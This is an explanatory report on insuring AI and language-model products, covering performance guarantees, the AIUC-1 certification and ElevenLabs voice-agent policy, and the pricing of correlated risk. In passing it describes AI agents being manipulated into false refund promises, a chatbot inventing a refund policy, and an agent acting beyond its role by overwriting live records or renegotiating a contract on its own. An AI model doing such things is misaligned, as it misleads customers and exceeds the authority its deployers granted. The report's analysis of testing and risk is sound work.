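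Suppose a vendor's inspection system has caught 97% of defects in the past, and the vendor guarantees 95%. If the customer's factory produces 1,000 defective parts during the guarantee period, the system will almost never miss the guarantee by chance. With only 100 defective parts, it will miss the guarantee about 8% of the time, even if it still catches 97% on average. The insurer therefore has to consider how many cases the system will be measured on as well as its average catch rate.

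In a discussion of Munich Re's contracts, the podcast Data Science Conversations mentions guarantees of 99.9% for detecting card fraud and 100% for finding faults in solar panels. No detector is perfect, so under a 100% guarantee the insurer expects to pay for some failures and can include their cost in the premium. In Armilla's 95% example, by contrast, the deployer seems to bear the cost of the expected errors.

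Munich Re also offers cover that uses human performance as the benchmark. In one of its examples, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and Munich Re pays for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. This standard is appealing for a deployer deciding whether to automate a task, but the parties would need to agree on how a competent valuer would have valued the same house.

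### Guarantees for language models

In all of Bertram's examples, someone can later check the model's answer against an outcome, such as the price a house sells for or whether a transaction turns out to be fraudulent. A chatbot's answer about a tax rule often has no such outcome.

In *Insuring Generative AI*, Munich Re says it would insure a model for a single specified task, restrict the questions users can ask, and define hallucinations and false information precisely. It would test the model on a representative sample of inputs. The insurance would pay if harm occurred and the model had missed the agreed threshold.

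The furniture shop's assistant is too general for that approach, but one part of it might qualify. A vendor could guarantee that 99% of answers to "How many days do I have to return this item?" will match the shop's returns database. Software could check each answer, which would avoid arguments between reviewers. Answers about whether a sofa suits a small flat would remain uninsured.

When the underlying model changes, Munich Re may pause the guarantee or the insurance, change the threshold, or charge more if it expects or detects a significant fall in performance. These terms protect Munich Re from a faulty update that affects hundreds of insured products in the same week, but such an update is also one of the main reasons a vendor would want insurance. If Munich Re paused the insurance while the vendor's promise to its customers remained in force, the vendor would have to pay any claims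 itself. A vendor should therefore make sure both contracts pause under the same conditions.

Munich Re reports that it insured its first language model in 2019, but it doesn't name the client or the guaranteed level. Most of the clients on Munich Re's *aiSure* product page use AI to detect fraud or malware, value assets or assess loans. The named client with the product closest to text may be Sustaind, whose software tracks legal requirements in more than 120 countries with backing from a Munich Re company. Armilla names Accend, which had a language model product for assessing risk and needed an independent audit to bid for work from a financial technology company. Accend's co-founder says Armilla was able to offer a warranty on the system's performance targets, but doesn't disclose the targets. No insurer appears to have published a language model contract with its threshold, so outsiders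 can't compare what these guarantees require.

### Limits, prices and claims

Nearly all the available facts about this insurance come from the companies selling it. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer named it in a public description, and they warn that this measures what insurers advertise, not what they would pay. They would have counted substantially fewer threats as covered if they had required evidence from the policy wording.

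| | Armilla liability policy | aiSure for vendors | aiSure for deployers' own losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Performance below initial expectations | Missed guarantee | Missed performance threshold |
| Who receives compensation | People with claims against the policyholder | The vendor's customers | The deployer |
| Published limit | $25 million or more in the Chaucer package | Up to €15 million through Mosaic | None found |
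| Published price | None found | None found | None found |
| Published claims paid | None found | None found | None found |

The missing prices are a serious gap for anyone using the break-even formula, because a premium adds to the cost of each answer, while the expected payment from the insurer reduces C, the cost of a wrong answer. In the 100,000-answer example, a one-in-ten chance of a year at 85% accuracy, when the insurers would pay $40,000, gives an expected payment of $4,000 a year. A $10,000 premium would be poor value for claims that small, but might be worthwhile for a company that could not survive a $2 million lawsuit.

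Bertram said that this type of insurance already has claims experience, but gave no figures. Insurers have little other evidence to work from. Of 249 generative AI lawsuits that RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models, which are different risks from a deployed model's wrong answers. Ropes & Gray reports that specialist insurers, particularly at Lloyd's, have shown some interest in covering AI-enhanced software but often decline to cover language models because they find them too unpredictable to price. Other insurers are trying to make the risk easier to price by testing agents against a common standard, such as AIUC-1, before they offer cover.

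## ElevenLabs and the AIUC-1 standard: insurance based on test results

ElevenLabs sells software for building voice agents, which answer calls, book appointments and make sales in a synthetic voice. On 11 February 2026, the company announced what it called a first-of-its-kind insurance policy for these agents (ElevenLabs, 2026). To get the policy, it had to pass an assessment under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC uses tests mainly to decide who can buy insurance and at what price, whereas Armilla's liability cover depends on how far a product falls below its assessed performance.

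### From 5,835 tests to a policy

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six areas, according to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear's guide for ElevenLabs' website. The areas are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The requirements are supported by 130 controls: 65 are mandatory, and 65 depend on what the agent does. Reliability, the area most closely related to a residual failure rate, has only four requirements. They call for safeguards against hallucinated answers, limits on the actions an agent can take in other software, and outside testing of both.

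Certification usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the agent's existing safeguards and policies with the standard.
2. The company fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the live system with thousands of test scenarios.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence, and AIUC issues a certificate if the agent passes.

AIUC bases its test scenarios on past failures and on research. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, gave the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy. Because of that failure, AIUC checks for hallucinations that could cost someone money. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

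The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter and may update the standard just as often. A faulty model update released the day after a retest could go unnoticed for almost three months unless the company ran its own checks.

### What counts as failing

AIUC does not appear to have published its scoring rules or a maximum failure rate. The requirement closest to a maximum is that companies have outside experts evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months and provide a report of the results as evidence (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*).

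Kvist explained that much of the standard concerns disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer tolerate different risks. That is reasonable for a standard that covers both, but it means a buyer can't infer a failure rate from the certificate. The buyer has to read the full audit report, which according to Limebear gives pass and fail rates for each risk category, and apply its own threshold to them.

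According to Kvist, up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round of AIUC's tests. After a company adds safeguards to its agent, the rate often falls by 90%, which would leave 2.5%. Whether AIUC would certify an agent at 2.5% presumably depends on the attack. That rate might be tolerable for attacks that coax an agent into a rude remark, but not for ones that get it to read out another customer's address.

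ElevenLabs published the number of tests but not the number its agents failed. Spread evenly, 5,835 tests come to about 417 per category. Even if the agents passed every test in a category, by the rule of three, the true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be up to 0.7%. The rate on ordinary calls could be much lower, since most callers aren't trying to trick the agent. It could also be higher for a problem nobody thought to test, such as a regional accent that makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty".

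Repeated rounds have a weakness too. A company that repairs its agent after seeing the first attacks will do better on similar attacks, but a new attacker won't stick to those. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised this with Kvist, citing a paper in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they faced. Kvist replied that no system is unbreakable and that when to stop testing is "a judgment call", a matter of cost against confidence. (Labenz is an investor in AIUC, though he asked the harder questions anyway.)

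### What the policy covers

ElevenLabs has not named the insurer or published the policy's limit, deductible or premium. It gives one example of an insurable loss, an agent giving a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of another interview with Kvist, lists data leaks, unauthorised advice and hallucinations that cause financial loss. According to the summary, companies choose their three to five most important risks and buy cover for those. A company that passes tests in 14 categories may therefore be insured in only some of them.

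It is also unclear whom the policy protects. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Suppose the furniture shop builds a telephone agent on the platform, the agent misstates the returns deadline, and a customer sues the shop for $400. The policy might pay the shop's customer, or it might pay only if the shop then sued ElevenLabs. Until the shop knows which applies and what the limit is, it can't subtract any insurance payment from the cost of a wrong answer in its break-even calculation.

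The shop could get its own certificate. ElevenLabs estimates that agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the work done, and Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified its enquiry agent in four weeks. According to Limebear, setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. The remaining work matters because the shop writes its own instructions and supplies its own returns page, and an agent on a well-tested platform will still repeat a wrong deadline from that page.

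### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser says these combined roles raise the most consequential question about the scheme, and cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. The company seeking certification pays for it, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. That arrangement gave the agencies a reason to rate bonds too highly, and many highly rated bonds failed.

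Outside auditors provide a partial check. Schellman, the first accredited firm, gathers evidence and writes the report, but AIUC does the technical testing. AIUC also accredits the auditors, and the company seeking a certificate chooses among them. A second firm offers the service with provisional accreditation, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*. Competition may lower the price but could also favour auditors that ask fewer questions.

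Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company being audited decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A buyer should check that these match the product it will use. ElevenLabs helped shape the requirements for voice agents. Companies often help shape technical standards because they know how their products fail, but this gives ElevenLabs some influence over the requirements it is audited against.

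AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a financial reason to be strict. Under their original plan, established insurers would carry the risk, as they do for Armilla, and pay AIUC according to the profit on its policies. If AIUC certified bad agents and claims were high, it would earn little or nothing, and the insurers might stop working with it. Rating agencies had no such stake in the bonds they rated. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related case for mandatory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment of AI developers.

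This answer is sound but incomplete, because AIUC also earns certification fees, which Kvist confirmed run from five to six figures. Suppose it charges $100,000 to certify an agent and expects a $30,000 share of the profit on the policy. It would lose both by turning away a doubtful agent, but only the $30,000 if it certified the agent and claims were heavy. When a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC faces no underwriting loss.

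The threat of losing its insurers is much more serious, but they may take years to notice poor testing. Suppose each policy has a 1% annual chance of a large claim after careful testing and a 2% chance after careless testing. With 50 policies, an insurer would see no large claim in 61% of years under careful testing and 36% under careless testing. One year without a large claim would therefore be weak evidence of careful testing. An insurer could protect itself sooner by paying a separate firm to retest a few certified agents each year.

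### Why insurers have so few claims to learn from

An insurer normally sets a price from past claims. If 1,000 similar shops made 20 claims last year, averaging $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000 per shop, and the insurer adds something for its costs, profit and the chance of a worse year. Hardly anyone has such figures for language model products.

*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. The lawsuits seem to be the ones RAND examined, mostly over intellectual property or model training. The natural defendant in those suits is the developer, and in a deepfake case it is whoever made the fake. Neither kind of case involves an ordinary error by a deployer's product, such as a shop's assistant getting a date wrong.

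Recorded cases are probably also scarce because most deployers' losses are small. Rajiv Dattani, who co-founded AIUC with Kvist, told The Cognitive Revolution that companies write off many small AI losses, so insurers never see them. If a shop refunds a misled customer $400, no lawsuit or news story follows. Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada became public only because the airline refused to pay. The lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence of how often deployed products fail, and an insurer that treated it as evidence of safety would charge too little.

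Claims data also goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. An insurer with three years of claims would mostly have data on products far less capable than the ones it now insures.

### Test scores as a substitute for claims

Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers use scores from performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data". They also want prices to reflect an agent's specifications and safeguards, as a car insurer might give a discount for airbags. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works at AIUC, which sells such tests. His many co-authors include Kvist, Dattani, and people at insurers, brokers and universities.

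AIUC's sales pitch follows the same logic. Kvist told Fortune that agents that pass the audit could get better terms (Sharon Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Dattani said that, to set prices, testers would record how often and in what way an agent fails, and insurers would estimate what each failure would have cost, as they already know how to do for a data leak or a court case.

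But a test can't supply every number in that calculation. Suppose the furniture shop's telephone agent takes 120,000 calls a year, and one caller in 1,000 presses it to promise a refund the shop doesn't owe. In testing, the agent gives in 2.5% of the times it is pressed, and each false promise costs $400.

| Callers who press for a refund | Agent gives in | False promises a year | Expected loss |
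|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% (before repairs) | 30 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% (after repairs) | 3 | $1,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% (after repairs) | 30 | $12,000 |

The test measured only the second column. If the insurer's estimate of how many callers will press for refunds is off by a factor of ten, the error cancels out the entire benefit of the repairs. The insurer could get that number from the shop's call records or a pilot. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how much a policyholder uses AI, which would help estimate the total number of calls but not what callers ask for.

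Dattani also proposed policies that pay a sum agreed in advance, say $1 million, when records show that an agent did not behave as it should. This would avoid a long court case and simplify the insurer's calculation, because only the frequency of payouts would be uncertain. But the deployer would receive the same $1 million whether its loss was $50,000 or $5 million.

Another start-up, Klaimee, sets prices from public data about the agent, 30 questions about how the company governs it and more than 100 test attacks. It promises to finish within 24 hours. Even if 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate of such attacks could still be 3%, so a test of that size can identify a badly protected agent but can't distinguish a good one from an excellent one. AIUC expects to lose money at first while it collects data, according to TBPN Digest, so its early premiums may be largely guesswork.

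### A premium for one task

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the record of everything an agent did during a task, such as reading a file or changing a database. The method scores each action by how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it happened and how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused any harm. It then combines those scores with what the customer has at stake. The risk is small if an agent only reads files, but overwriting a bank's records could cause ruinous losses.

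The premium is

(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × tail loss + administrative cost

where the tail loss is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The first term pays for ordinary claims, with a margin θ. The second helps pay for the capital that the insurer must keep for bad outcomes, and λ sets how much weight they get.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to repair how a program reads dates and then convert a live customer database. It reads six files, edits one, runs a test, converts the database and checks the result. After the test, the estimated chance of a failure is 5.9%. The conversion raises it to 22.6%, because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run, and the estimate ends at 22.1%. A failure would cost $29,200, so the expected loss is 0.221 × $29,200, or $6,453. Xu and colleagues put the tail loss at about $18,327. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and $50 for administration,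 the premium is

1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324.

The tail loss looks too low. If 22.1% of cases are failures, the worst 5% must all be failures, so their average loss should be at least $29,200. That would raise the premium to $15,586.

Few companies would pay either amount to insure one database conversion, and they shouldn't need to. Xu and colleagues assume that a human review costs this kind of customer $80. If the reviewer insisted on a trial run and this halved the chance of failure, the expected loss would fall by more than $3,200. They recommend a review whenever it prevents more expected loss than it costs, and in this example their system could have stopped the agent just before it touched the live records. The half of the paper about reviews seems to me more useful than the half about premiums, since a premium only moves a loss to someone else.

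### How far the pricing results can be trusted

The researchers compared their trace-based price with a flat price for every customer of the same product. Across 25,000 simulated tasks, the flat price differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for the trace-based price.

Much of that improvement comes from the simulation's design. The simulator gave each task a hidden probability of failure, then generated a trace from that probability with a little noise. The pricing method had to recover the probability from the trace, which was bound to be easier than with a real agent. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is therefore useful, but far too weak to expect a 97% cut in pricing error.

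The loss amounts are also partly invented, because Xu and colleagues had no insurance claims from AI agents and instead assigned losses using rules based on public incidents. An expert accepted 295 of 300 resulting labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but can't confirm the dollar amounts. The researchers present the results as a way to compare pricing policies, not as rates an insurer should charge.

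The argument against flat prices doesn't depend on the exact figures. In the simulation, a flat price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. The overcharged customers would leave, the average risk of those who stayed would rise, and the insurer would have to raise the price again. An insurer that charged every ElevenLabs customer the same premium could have this problem, since a voice agent that books haircuts and one that discusses loans can share a platform and a certificate.

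Accurate premiums may also be too low to cover claims and administrative costs. With λ at 0.3, as in the database example, premiums covered these costs in only 23.8% of the simulated portfolios. Raising λ to 1 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. The same change would raise the $12,324 premium to $25,153.

### Why the agent's job has to be narrow

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price only an agent with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. The number of past cases an insurer needs grows with the number of features it must track, and a defined role limits the number of features. Suppose an order-tracking agent can take ten kinds of action over at most 20 steps, which gives up to 200 features. A general assistant with 500 kinds of action and 1,000 steps could have 500,000 features.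 All else being equal, the insurer would need 2,500 times as many cases for the general assistant.

Another reason is that, after a loss, someone has to decide whether the agent was doing insured work. This is easy if the policy covers answers about deliveries and the agent misquoted a delivery date, but much harder if the policy covers "assistance" and the agent decided on its own to renegotiate a supplier contract.

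The researchers accept that predicting the losses of general-purpose agents may be possible in principle, and the mathematics doesn't prove that such agents are uninsurable. ElevenLabs promotes its policy as insuring agents "just like any other employee". Insurers do cover lawyers and doctors, whose work varies a great deal, but they have decades of claims and a licensing system to rely on. Requiring a narrow role is sensible for now and resembles Munich Re's insistence on a single specified task, though it would exclude many of the agents that companies most want to deploy.

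### When one fault reaches every customer

Insurance works by pooling risks. One shop's losses are unpredictable, but the average across 10,000 shops is fairly steady as long as their losses are independent. Losses from language model products often aren't, because many products share a supplier. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, and ElevenLabs alone supports more than three million voice agents. In its *Response to Consultation*, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that it agreed with the board's account of AI risks, which included dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour.

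Xu and colleagues show what a shared fault does to the pool. Let q be the chance that one occurs in a given year, μ₀ the average claim per customer in a normal year and μ₁ the average in a year with the fault. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

and not zero. The number of customers has dropped out of the formula, so selling more policies can't reduce the variance below this level.

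Suppose a faulty model update occurs in one year out of 20. The average claim is $1,000 in a normal year and $21,000 in a year with the fault. Individual customers' claims vary around those averages with a standard deviation of $20,000. The table gives the standard deviation of the average claim, which measures how much the insurer's cost per customer typically differs from the expected cost.

| Customers | No shared fault possible | Shared fault in 1 year out of 20 |
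|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2,000 | $4,796 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $4,363 |
| 1,000,000 | $20 | $4,359 |

Growing from 100 customers to a million makes the average claim per customer 100 times steadier if the customers have no shared fault, but hardly any steadier if they do. The expected claim over many years is $2,000 per customer, so an insurer with 10,000 customers might charge each $3,000 and collect $30 million a year. In a normal year it would pay out $10 million and keep a surplus of $20 million. In a year when the shared fault occurred, it would owe $210 million, and the $180 million shortfall would use up the surplus of nine normal years. If the fault occurred in the second year, the insurer would need outside capital to pay the claims.

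Better testing can lower q, but certification may also make agents more alike. If every certified company adopts the same filter to pass the same test, a flaw in that filter becomes another shared fault.

Insurers can buy reinsurance, limit what they pay for any one event, or refuse to cover it. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses from failures at model providers until they can insure that risk. This leaves the deployer without cover for a fault it can't prevent or repair, and for which the provider will pay little under its own contract. For the largest losses, Kvist points to American nuclear power, where operators must carry insurance and the government covers losses above a fixed amount.

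Even when a policy covers a shared fault, the payment can depend on how the contract counts claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe the same difficulty in professional liability insurance, where an insurer might treat linked losses from a system-wide error as one claim or as many. Suppose a bad update causes the furniture shop's agent to mislead 500 trade customers, who lose $2,000 each. The policy has a $10,000 deductible and pays up to $500,000 per claim. If the losses count as 500 claims, each falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one $1 million claim, the insurer pays $500,000. With three losses of $400,000 each, the shop would do better with separate claims. The insurer would pay $500,000 for one claim but $1.17 million for three, unless the policy also had a lower annual limit.
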